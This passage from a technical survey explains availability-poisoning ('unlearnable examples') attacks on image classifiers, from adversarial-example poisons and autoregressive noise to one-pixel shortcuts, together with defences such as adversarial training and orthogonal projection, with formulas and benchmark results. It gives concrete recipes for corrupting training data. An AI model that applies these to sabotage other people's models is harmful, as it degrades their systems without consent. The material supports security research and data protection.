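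A data owner has to fix ε when publishing the data, but the trainer can try several defence budgets afterwards. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on noise of 8/255, adversarial training worked well with a budget of 6/255, and accuracy declined gradually at larger budgets. In their comparison of defences, methods based on adversarial training restored accuracy to 84.00% on images with error-minimising noise and 81.06% on those with Robust Error-Minimising noise.

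## Adversarial examples made on a frozen model

To make error-minimising noise, an attacker has to keep retraining the surrogate as the noise changes. A simpler method is to train the surrogate once on clean data, freeze it, and perturb each training image until the surrogate misclassifies it. Such slightly altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and researchers developed them to attack trained models at test time. Fowl and colleagues found that they also make strong poison if the attacker keeps the original labels.

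### The two objectives

Let θ̂ be the surrogate's frozen weights. In the untargeted version, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\hat\theta),y_i).$$

The formula includes no training run and no model trained on the poison. It is the same frozen-weight objective that did not distinguish the best attack from three worse ones in the one-weight example. Each term involves a single image, so the attacker can perturb the images separately and in any order.

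The gradient of this objective shows where it pushes an image. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's score is the probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct. Suppose the surrogate gives a picture of a dog a 90% probability of being a dog, 8% a cat and 2% a frog. The derivatives are then −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02, so the attacker pushes the dog score down and pushes the cat score up four times as hard as the frog score. As the cat score rises, its share of the push grows. The untargeted attack therefore tends to move each image towards the wrong class to which the surrogate initially gives the highest probability, and this class can differ between two pictures of dogs.

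In the targeted version, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. A fixed rule g assigns every class a different one, for example cat to dog, and the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\hat\theta),g(y_i)).$$

The attacker moves every dog image towards the class "cat" but keeps the label "dog". Later papers call this targeted adversarial poisoning, or TAP. "Targeted" refers to the class that the attacker moves an image towards, but the aim is still to lower accuracy on test images in general.

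### What the poisoned network learns

Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons*, an earlier workshop version of the same work. They used 250 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to make changes of up to 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 6.25% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.56% after training on clean data. Accuracy was 19.93% with error-minimising noise and 90.52% with random noise of the same size.

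The trained network classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations. The problem was not ordinary overfitting, because the network failed even on the unperturbed versions of its training images.

Fowl and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding by Ilyas and colleagues, that images contain features which help a classifier but which small perturbations can change. Perturbing a picture of a dog towards "cat" adds such features of cats, and the trainer's network learns to associate them with the label "dog". The outline of the dog is still visible, so the network could have relied on that instead. On a clean picture of a cat, the outline then favours "cat" while the finer features favour "dog", and an accuracy of 6% means that the finer features usually determine the prediction.

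To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues gave each poisoned image the label that the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog image perturbed to be classified as a cat was labeled "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images. The labels alone might explain some of this accuracy, because they contain information about the surrogate's decision boundaries. To check, they had the surrogate label images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with CIFAR-10's classes. Training on those images gave 30.19% accuracy, above the 10% expected from guessing but far below 78.98%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the perturbed images, although training on them still gave accuracy almost 16 points lower than training on clean data.

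They also ran a targeted attack that moved every image of a class towards one other class. Heatmaps showed that the attack's pattern matched the poisoned network's predictions on clean images. If the attacker moves dogs towards "cat", the trained network tends to classify clean images of cats as dogs. Such a network would score badly against the true labels but well against permuted labels, where pictures of cats are labelled "dog".

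This makes no difference to a saboteur as long as the trainer does not notice. A data owner has more reason to worry, because a trainer with a few clean, labelled pictures could work out the permutation and rename the network's outputs. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* similarly objects to treating the lowest accuracy as the best protection, because a model that consistently maps one class to another has learned features of both. By that standard, an owner should aim for accuracy close to chance, which is 10% for ten classes, so 6.25% is too low.

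Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples with their original labels, but it does not ruin the model, because the perturbations keep changing and the model has to classify a whole neighbourhood of each image correctly. A model trained on poisoned images only has to fit one fixed perturbation per image, and can use that perturbation to predict the label.

### The dispute over error-maximising noise

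Huang and colleagues had tried the untargeted objective a few months earlier and concluded that the resulting noise, which they called error-maximising noise, did not work. When they applied a separate perturbation to each image, a network trained on the images learned almost as well as it would have from clean ones. They presented error-minimising noise as the only sample-wise noise that prevented learning.

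| | Huang and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues, workshop version |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Perturbed images | All of CIFAR-10's training set | All of CIFAR-10's training set |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps | 20 | 250 |
| Image transformations while making the noise | None described | Yes |
| Result for a ResNet-18 | Learning continued (shown as curves) | 6.25% accuracy |

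*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the different outcomes to the number of steps. More steps may well help, but probably by strengthening the features of the wrong class rather than by allowing larger changes. Huang and colleagues do not give the step size for this attack, but at the ε/10 they used for error-minimising noise, 20 steps are enough to cross the allowed range. A test-time attack only needs the model to give a wrong answer, whereas a new network has to learn something from poison. The untargeted loss keeps rising after the first wrong answer, as the surrogate becomes more confident in its mistake.

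The evidence that step count alone determines whether the poison works is weak. Fowl and colleagues' full paper compares 50, 100 and 250 steps, but not 20. The workshop version reports that the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, makes effective poison, although PGD does better. If one step can be enough, it is hard to see why 20 would be too few.

The image transformations are another possible explanation. Fowl and colleagues randomly transformed the images while making the noise and differentiated through the transformations, which should help the noise remain effective when a trainer crops and flips the images. Huang and colleagues' trainer shifted, cropped, flipped and rotated the images, so noise made without this precaution might have lost some of its effect.

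The choice of which results to report may also have widened the gap. According to an appendix to the full paper, the untargeted figures come from the better-performing sets of poison, so a typical set may do less damage. Such variation between sets would fit how the untargeted attack works, since it moves each image to its own nearest wrong class and the pattern across a class depends on the surrogate.

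Huang and colleagues' class-wise experiment suggests that this consistency matters. When they made one error-maximising perturbation for each class and added it to every image in that class, the network did stop learning useful features. Its accuracy on clean images never rose above 50%, and fell after about the fifteenth pass through the data. Both experiments used the same type of loss, so maximising the surrogate's error does not by itself prevent the poisoning from working.

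Huang and colleagues therefore showed only that one way of making error-maximising noise fails, but their conclusion was broader. Fowl and colleagues showed that the objective can work, but not that it needs 250 steps. Separating the explanations would require generating poison with both step counts on the same surrogate, with and without the transformations, and training on several sets of poison from each combination.

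### Gradient alignment

An attacker can also use a frozen surrogate to predict the effect of one training step. As in Deep Confuse, a step that fits the perturbed images should raise the loss on clean ones. Lu and colleagues trace the method to a targeted attack by Geiping and colleagues, which Fowl and colleagues adapted to availability poisoning in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021).

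The attacker first needs a loss that is low when the network gets clean images wrong. If p is the probability of the correct label, one such loss is

$$\mathcal{L}'=-\log(1-p).$$

Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would give a gradient in the same direction for each image, but would give little weight to images the surrogate already classifies confidently. The loss above multiplies each image's gradient by p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 99%. A well-trained surrogate classifies most of its training images confidently, and those are the images the attacker wants a new network to get wrong.

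For a fully perturbed training set, the two gradients are

$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}'(f(x_i;\hat\theta),y_i),\qquad g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)=\nabla_\theta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\hat\theta),y_i).$$

With cosine similarity as the measure of agreement, the attacker minimises

$$1-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}^{\top}\,g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}(\delta)\|}.$$

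The value is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. At 0, a training step towards fitting the poison is also a step towards misclassifying clean images. The attacker has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the pixels, which requires second derivatives but no inverse Hessian or simulated training run.

The objective guarantees this only at θ̂. The trainer starts from random weights and may never come near θ̂, because the surrogate reached θ̂ by training on clean data. Deep Confuse, by contrast, imposes its condition throughout a simulated training run.

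As with a short unroll, the poison's effect can change direction during training. In the one-weight example, the most harmful attack moves the inputs to 0.5 and 1.5. The gradient of the poisoned training loss is then 5w − 7, and that of the test loss is 2(w − 0.9). At the clean solution, w = 1, these are −2 and +0.2, so a step that lowers the training loss raises the test loss, as the attacker wants. At w = 0.5 they are −4.5 and −0.8, so the same step lowers both losses. Training that starts from zero therefore improves the model at first. The attack still succeeds because training continues to w = 1.4. The gradients need not be opposed throughout training, but checking them at one point does not show where training will end.

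Measurements on real networks show similar changes, although for other kinds of poison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* trained a ResNet-18 on TAP images and measured the cosine similarity between its gradients on clean and perturbed images. The similarity was 0.62 at random initialization, 1.00 in the first pass through the data, 0.94 in the third, 0.06 in the fourth and about −0.02 in the tenth. Early in training, a step that fitted the poison therefore also fitted the clean images. By the tenth pass, such a step did almost nothing to fit the clean images, but it did not consistently work against them.

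Published results for gradient alignment vary too much to rank it precisely. Fowl and colleagues report 36.83% accuracy in the workshop version and 53.67% in the full paper for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with this method. Both figures show serious damage, but the same team reports far more damage from adversarial examples, which are also simpler to make.

### Using several checkpoints

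One frozen model knows only the features it relied on at the end of its training. Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses several versions of the surrogate instead. While training it on clean data, the attacker saves the weights at intervals, and then makes perturbations that work against all of these checkpoints together. With m checkpoints θ̂₁ to θ̂ₘ, a simple objective of this kind is

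$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\hat\theta_j),g(y_i)).$$

The checkpoints require no extra training, because the attacker has to train the surrogate anyway. Early checkpoints may rely on features that the finished network has replaced, and the trainer's network will probably pass through similar stages. MetaPoison also averages over networks at different stages, but it trains them on the poison while crafting it. SEP's checkpoints all come from training on clean data, so SEP still does not model how the poison changes training.

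*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* retested both methods in one set-up. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10. Each row from rotation to Mixup adds one transformation to the usual crops and flips.

| Trainer's method | Clean images | Error-minimising | TAP | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 83.93 | 21.43 | 35.90 | 28.43 |
| Crops and flips | 91.45 | 24.82 | 19.11 | 8.94 |
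| Rotation | 92.05 | 28.67 | 21.18 | 19.68 |
| Changes of perspective | 93.38 | 29.77 | 21.47 | 23.70 |
| Mixup | 93.87 | 48.26 | 20.30 | 10.48 |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 86.41 | 85.91 | 83.93 | 74.34 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 80.59 | 80.21 | 77.77 | 72.17 |

SEP beats TAP in every row except the one for changes of perspective. Among the non-adversarial rows, both attacks are weakest when the trainer doesn't augment the images. If augmentation destroyed the noise, we would expect them to be strongest there. The trainer's augmentation is therefore a less likely explanation for Huang and colleagues' failure, though their noise came from a different procedure.

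Adversarial training restores most of the accuracy lost to TAP. It is less effective against SEP, which still lowers accuracy by 12 points at 4/255 and 8 points at 8/255, even though its attacker uses checkpoints from ordinary training. In the same tests, Robust Error-Minimising noise, which is designed with this defence in mind, lowered accuracy much further at 4/255, to 42.84%, but had no effect at 8/255.

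These attacks take a lot of computation even though the surrogate is frozen. Taking 250 steps on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images requires 12.5 million image gradients, as many as 250 epochs of ordinary training. In the retest, making the perturbations took about 11 hours for TAP and 7.5 for SEP, compared with less than half an hour for error-minimising noise. SEP was faster than TAP even though it uses several models at every step, presumably because it takes fewer steps per image.

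### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs correctly labelled clean images, both to train the surrogate and to know which class to move each image away from. An owner with only a few photographs would have to train the surrogate on other people's pictures of the same classes, or find a suitable model that someone else has trained. Owners who protect their pictures separately would also need to agree on g. If one moves dogs towards "cat" and another towards "horse", the pattern in the training data is less consistent.

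The trainer's network must learn the same features that fool the surrogate, so the trainer's architecture matters if it changes which features a network learns. In the workshop version, poison made on a ResNet-18 transferred well, with clean test accuracy of 6.11% for MobileNetV2, 7.03% for GoogLeNet, 7.16% for DenseNet-121 and 10.98% for VGG-19. All of these are convolutional networks, so the test is only weak evidence about transfer to a very different architecture.

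## Fixed patterns that need no model of the trainer

The attacks on deep networks described so far all use a stand-in for the trainer, such as a simulated training run, a kernel formula or a surrogate network. An attacker can instead choose a pattern for each class in advance and add it to that class's images. The attacker often needs to know only the labels and the image size. Huang and colleagues' random class-wise noise is the simplest example, but a trainer can expose it by averaging the images of a class. Later designs therefore often vary the pattern from image to image.

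### Linearly separable noise

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, generate noise that a linear classifier can sort by class. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the attacker follows these steps:

1. Give each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Arrange the point's 25 coordinates in a 5 × 5 grid, enlarge each one into a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and crop the result to 32 × 32.
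4. Scale the pattern down and add it to the image.

Yu and colleagues limit the pattern's ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the limit is √3072 × 6/255, or about 1.30. Changing every value by 6/255 would reach this limit exactly, but some values can change by more if others change by less.

Without the patches, test accuracy stayed high when the trainer cropped and flipped the images, probably because a shift of a few pixels scrambles fine-grained noise but leaves most of a large patch in place.

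With the patches, a ResNet-18 reached 13.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.69% on clean data, and 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 79.7%. Yu and colleagues generated the noise for CIFAR-10 in less than three seconds, but needed about an hour each for error-minimising noise and adversarial examples. They also repeated Huang and colleagues' test on the faces of 50 people. Accuracy on those people fell to 13.6%, and this time the attacker needed no photographs of anyone else.

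### Autoregressive noise

In an autoregressive process, each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses such processes to generate noise. The attacker fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides a 3 × 3 window across the image and computes the bottom-right value from the other eight. Each class has its own eight weights for each colour channel.

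The matrix on the left holds the published weights for one channel of one class, rounded to two decimal places. The matrix on the right is a window with made-up starting values:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.16&0.27&0.18\\0.00&-0.02&0.35\\0.01&0.06&\cdot\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\1&-1&0\\3&1&?\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each value by the weight in the same position and adding the results gives 0.61 for the missing value. The window then moves one pixel to the right, and the new value becomes one of its eight inputs.

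A small filter made of the same eight weights, with −1 in the empty corner, can recognise this noise. On this window it gives 0.61 − 0.61 = 0, and it gives zero at every other position too, whatever the random start and however much the attacker scales the noise down. The corresponding filter for another published class gives 1.67 on the same window. Before rounding, the eight weights add up to one, so the filter also gives zero on flat areas of the image, which would otherwise interfere with the result.

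Convolutional networks are built from filters of this kind. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, with one filter per class. Without any training, the network perfectly classified 5,000 noise patterns from each of ten processes.

The weights come from a random search that discards any that make the noise grow without limit or resemble an existing class too closely. The search took about 11 hours on one processor for ten classes, but an attacker needs to run it only once. The same weights worked on three datasets, lowering a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, from 96.40% to 6.77% on SVHN and from 83.65% to 11.65% on STL-10. The noise also transferred to a vision transformer, a network not built around convolutions, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.66%. Error-minimising and error-maximising noise of the same ℓ₂ length left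 it at about 41%.

On CIFAR-10 the noise has an ℓ₂ norm of 1, the same as changing every pixel value by about 4.6/255. The noise does not fit a per-pixel bound well, because a few values can be large and clipping them would break the weighted-sum rule. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead scaled the whole pattern down so that its largest value was 8/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose to 20.49%.

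### Blur filters and single pixels

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images of each class with a different filter instead of adding noise. One randomly chosen entry of the filter is 1, and the attacker draws the others at random between 0 and a blur parameter, which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10. The attacker then divides each filtered image by its largest value to bring the pixels back into range. A secret seed determines the filters. The owner also has to delete the originals, because the paper's claim that nobody can reverse the blur assumes that the trainer has no matching clean images.

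This took 10.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.66% to 18.48%. Adversarial training raised it only to 44.4%. But the attack has no limit on how far a pixel may change, and blurring changes the edges of objects most. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tested a version restricted to 8/255, and a ResNet-18 trained on it with crops and flips reached 87.45%, only four points below its accuracy on clean data. The attack's resistance to adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker can do within the usual limit.

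The attack in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) changes the same pixel in every image of a class, by any amount. In the simplest version, the attacker needs only the labels and the image size to choose a position and a colour for each class. Turning one pixel from black to white has an ℓ₂ length of 1.73, almost the same as changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, but it exceeds the per-pixel bound more than thirtyfold. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a ResNet-18 trained on such images reached 15.35% accuracy. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 did not improve this (11.77%), as expected when the poison lies so far outside that budget.

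### A linear surrogate

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, which appeared in January 2026, describes a method of the same name, PIL for short. It does use a surrogate, but only a linear classifier, which makes no attempt to resemble the trainer's network. The attacker first trains the classifier on clean images, then looks for a perturbation δ for each image x that minimises

$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),y)+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

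The first term is low when the linear classifier can predict the label from δ alone. The second, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is low when the classifier cannot tell which class x − δ belongs to. The attacker keeps each change within 8/255 and publishes x − δ. Subtracting δ removes the evidence the linear classifier uses, so the method resembles making adversarial examples on a frozen linear model. Because the first term does not depend on the image, it pushes all images of a class in much the same direction, a consistency that untargeted adversarial examples can lack.

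A ResNet-18 trained on PIL's images reached 12.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on 100 ImageNet classes. Training on clean data gave 92.11%, 72.70% and 66.00%. Generating the CIFAR-10 perturbations took 40.5 seconds, about one-fortieth of the time for error-minimising noise and less than a thousandth of the time for Robust Error-Minimising noise. PIL also withstands some changes to the images better than Yu and colleagues' noise. When the trainer converted the images to greyscale, accuracy was 17.01% with PIL and 82.79% with their noise. However, adversarial training at 4/255 restored accuracy to 83.36% with PIL, compared with 86.41% on clean data.

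The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They come from different papers with different training settings, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Limit on the change | Accuracy, before and after | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable noise | Labels, image size | ℓ₂ length of 1.30 | 94.69% → 13.54% | Under 3 seconds |
| Autoregressive noise | Labels, image size | ℓ₂ length of 1 | 93.62% → 11.75% | About 11 hours for reusable weights |
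| CUDA | Labels, the image to be blurred | Blur parameter of 0.3 | 94.66% → 18.48% | 10.8 seconds |
| One-pixel change | Labels, image size (simplest form) | One pixel, any amount | 94.37% → 15.35% | Not reported |
| PIL | Labelled images, a linear classifier | 8/255 per pixel value | 92.11% → 12.77% | 40.5 seconds |

### Easy patterns as shortcuts

Yu and colleagues explain these results by shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue, such as the grass behind a cow, that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. To see whether optimised attacks also supply such a cue, they trained linear classifiers on the perturbations alone to predict each one's class. The classifiers fitted 100% of the perturbations from Deep Confuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise and targeted adversarial examples, and 91.5% of those from untargeted adversarial examples. Linear classifiers fitted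 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacks optimise quite different objectives, none of which requires linear separability.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests more directly which cue a trained network follows. It adds perturbations from the training set to clean test images of unrelated classes and counts how often the network predicts the perturbation's class. The rate was 99.52% for autoregressive noise and 96.36% for PIL, so the image content has almost no effect on these networks' predictions when the pattern is present. The rate was only 17.97% for Robust Error-Minimising noise, even though that noise also ruins accuracy. A network trained on it may use each perturbation only in combination with the image it was made for, which a simple shortcut explanation does not account for.

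The same work proposes that unlearnable examples make networks behave more like linear models. When half of the training data was perturbed, all eight poisoning attacks tested made the network more vulnerable to a single-step adversarial attack, which works best on nearly linear functions. At 1/255, the adversarial attack reduced accuracy by an additional 10 to 25 points. This is weak evidence of linearity, because a network that has learned to rely on faint patterns would be easier to fool with small changes whether or not it was more linear.

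Yu and colleagues also call linear separability sufficient for an attack to succeed. If they mean separability of the noise as the attacker makes it, their own test without patches contradicts the claim, because that noise was linearly separable and the attack failed. The pattern must at least also survive the trainer's augmentation.

### A pattern that no linear classifier can sort

In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show that linear separability is not necessary either. They repeated the test on perturbations alone and again found nearly perfect separation for most attacks, but a linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images.

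A linear classifier cannot reliably separate two classes of these patterns because each pattern is exactly as likely as its negative. The random starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, and every later value is a weighted sum of them. Negating a pattern also negates its contribution to the classifier's score, so the classifier must get about half of the patterns wrong in at least one class. The hand-set convolutional network avoids this problem because it checks whether a filter's response is zero, and negating a pattern doesn't change the result of that check.

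Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity is a better criterion than linear separability. Whether a pattern is simple depends on the network. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer, fully connected network on images with autoregressive noise. Its accuracy was 56.75%, no lower than the 56.15% it reached when trained on clean images, whereas a ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 17.41%.

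Targeted adversarial examples are harder to explain, because they left the two-layer network at 55.78% accuracy even though a linear classifier can classify the perturbations with 100% accuracy. A pattern that is easy to classify on its own may be hard to detect once it is added to an image. Zhu, Miao and colleagues describe the linear separability of adversarial examples as poor, close to that of clean data. This seems to conflict with the 100% figure, unless they mean the perturbed images rather than the perturbations alone.

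### Useful features in poisoned networks

If a network learned only the shortcut, its internal features would be useless for classifying clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing a poisoned ResNet-18 and training a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. They repeated this for every saved checkpoint and reported the best result. An untrained network's features gave 35.97% accuracy, so accuracy well above that suggests the poisoned network learned useful features.

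| Poison used in training | Best accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|
| None (random features) | 35.97% |
| Targeted adversarial examples | 69.99% |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| NTGA | 57.12% |
| One-pixel change | 47.70% |
| Linearly separable noise | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% |

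With autoregressive and random noise, the useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and later deteriorated. The network evidently learns something about the images before it comes to rely on the shortcut. With adversarial examples and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training, although clean test accuracy stayed low. For adversarial examples, this fits Fowl and colleagues' view that the perturbations add real features of other classes.

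A data owner therefore can't take low test accuracy as proof that a model has learned nothing from the images. But the practical threat is smaller than the table suggests. In the 2022 experiments on autoregressive noise, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 10% of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 clean images, reached 81.01% accuracy. A trainer with that many clean images would have done better to discard the poisoned ones than to reuse their features in this way.

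### Removing the pattern by orthogonal projection

A pattern that a linear classifier can find is also one that a trainer can remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call their method orthogonal projection. The trainer first fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images, which gives a weight vector for each class. For CIFAR-10 these ten vectors form a matrix W with 3,072 rows. The trainer computes a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length one and span the same directions as W, then replaces every image x with

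$$x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

This removes the image's components along the ten directions and leaves the other 3,062 dimensions unchanged. The trainer then trains the real network on the result. Training the linear classifier takes little compute, so the method needs far less than adversarial training.

On clean images, the projection lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16%. It raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% under class-wise error-minimising noise, from 25.75% to 87.99% under Yu and colleagues' noise, and from 15.35% to 87.94% under one-pixel changes. Under NTGA, it doubled accuracy to 82.21%.

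It failed against autoregressive noise (13.03%), which has no linear direction to remove, and *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) cites this as a reason to try nonlinear methods. It also failed against targeted adversarial examples (14.74%). The trainer has to fit the linear classifier to whole images, and the directions that best predict the label in those images may not be the directions of the noise.

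### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues look for a property that linear and nonlinear patterns share. Let z be a network's internal features for a clean image and z′ its features for the poisoned version. Their mutual information,

$$I(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right],$$

measures how much one reveals about the other, and is zero when they are independent. The claim is that effective attacks lower it, so that what the network learns about poisoned images carries over poorly to clean ones.

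Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, so the features are first projected onto single dimensions. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for harmless random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise, 0.587 for adversarial examples and 0.562 for autoregressive noise. Three other estimators showed similar trends. The drop was larger in deeper networks, which fits the finding that some attacks barely affect shallow ones. Successive layers can amplify a small change to an image that would remain small in a linear model.

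Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the drop in mutual information was 0.78. The ten include two extremes, random noise and an attack designed to lower mutual information. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.57, and the remaining eight kinds of noise are too few to establish a close relationship. Autoregressive noise has the lowest mutual information of the eight, yet four of the others reduce accuracy more.

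They also based an attack, MI-UE, on this account. They prove an upper bound on mutual information that falls as the poisoned features within each class cluster more tightly. The proof treats another term in the bound as constant, although the perturbations can change it, so the bound motivates the method but does not guarantee the result. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise so that images of the same class have similar features and images of different classes do not. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took about 3.6 hours, and a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached only 9.95% accuracy. Under adversarial training with a budget of 6/255, accuracy was 45.55%, compared with 87.54% on clean data.

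That attack is strong, but its success fits the shortcut explanation just as well, because noise that gives a class similar features also identifies the class. If a network relies on the noise pattern and ignores the image, its poisoned features will carry little information about the clean ones, so the drop in mutual information may be a consequence of the shortcut rather than a separate cause of the attack's success.

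### Whether the attacker needs the two-level objective

An attacker can use fixed patterns instead of solving or approximating the two-level problem when all the training data are poisoned and the trainer uses ordinary training. These patterns reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 11% and 18%, which is close to chance, so the attacker has little to gain from better optimisation. The model learns the pattern as the trainer minimises the training loss, and the test loss rises because clean images lack the pattern. The two-level objective still defines the attacker's goal, but the attacker can reach that goal without computing a test loss.

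A model of the trainer becomes useful again when the trainer behaves less predictably and the attacker must keep the perturbations small. With adversarial training at 4/255, Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured 89.81% accuracy under autoregressive noise, the same as on clean data, and 39.45% under Robust Error-Minimising noise, which was designed with this defence in mind. The argument for fixed patterns also depends on every training image carrying one.

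## When the attacker controls only part of the training set

Huang and colleagues found that their error-minimising noise, like fixed patterns, depends on every training image carrying it. They perturbed a random share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then trained a ResNet-18 on the full set and on the remaining clean images alone. The table gives the model's clean test accuracy (%) in both cases.

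| Poison ratio ρ | Clean images left | Clean part alone | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 94.95 | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 93.75 | 94.38 | 94.24 |
| 40% | 30,000 | 92.56 | 93.10 | 92.99 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 89.77 | 91.90 | 91.10 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.23 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 19.93 | 16.42 |

With sample-wise noise, accuracy falls by about 8 points as the perturbed share of the training set, ρ, rises from 0 to 80%, and by another 67 points at 100%, when no clean images remain. The first 8 points are lost because there are fewer clean images, not because of the noise. Training on only the 10,000 clean images left at 80% gives 84.30% accuracy, and adding the 40,000 perturbed images raises this by 2.55 points. At every ratio, training on the mixture gives accuracy 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than training on the clean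 images alone.

A saboteur who could overwrite 80% of the images would therefore do slightly more damage by deleting them. The result is better for a data owner, because publishing the perturbed images helps the trainer little more than withholding them would. Huang and colleagues interpret the result this way, and add that a network trained on only the perturbed 80% still learned nothing useful.

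The clean images probably undo the effect because the network cannot fit them using the noise pattern alone, so it also learns features of the objects.

Lu and colleagues repeat the series for sample-wise noise alongside results for a simplified version of their own attack, which has no perturbation budget. Their version left accuracy at 93.22%, 92.80%, 91.85% and 85.77% for ratios of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Compared with Huang and colleagues' figures for the clean part alone, accuracy was lower only at 20%, by half a point. Some attacks do more harm. In the experiment with Bayes error optimisation described earlier, adding an unlearnable half to a clean half lowered accuracy by more than 21 points.

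### Covering a whole class

An attacker who perturbs a random 80% of CIFAR-10 still leaves about 1,000 clean pictures of each class. The result is quite different when the attacker perturbs every picture of one class and no others. Huang and colleagues did this for birds, which make up only 10% of the dataset. A network trained with class-wise noise on the birds misclassified almost all clean test pictures of birds, but its accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed, and it rarely mistook their pictures for birds.

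They got a similar result for four classes at once (aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks), using noise made on ImageNet. They also made sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10's ships and added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The network recognised up to 60% of clean ships early in training but had lost this ability by the end. Huang and colleagues suspect that ships share some features with classes in CIFAR-100.

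The share of a class that the attacker covers therefore matters more than the share of the dataset. This fits the earlier face-recognition result, in which the noise protected 50 people in a far larger collection.

### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

An attacker who can only add images leaves the clean set intact, so the poison has to outweigh the clean data's effect on training. Lu and colleagues designed Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) for this case. They model the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker moves first, so it must account for how the trainer will respond.

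The total derivative includes this response, and is the same implicit gradient that works against support vector machines. With F, G and H again standing for the training loss, the validation loss and the Hessian of F, and ξ for whatever the attacker adjusts, it is

$$\frac{dG}{d\xi}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\xi}\right)^{\top}v,\qquad\text{where } Hv=\nabla_\theta G.$$

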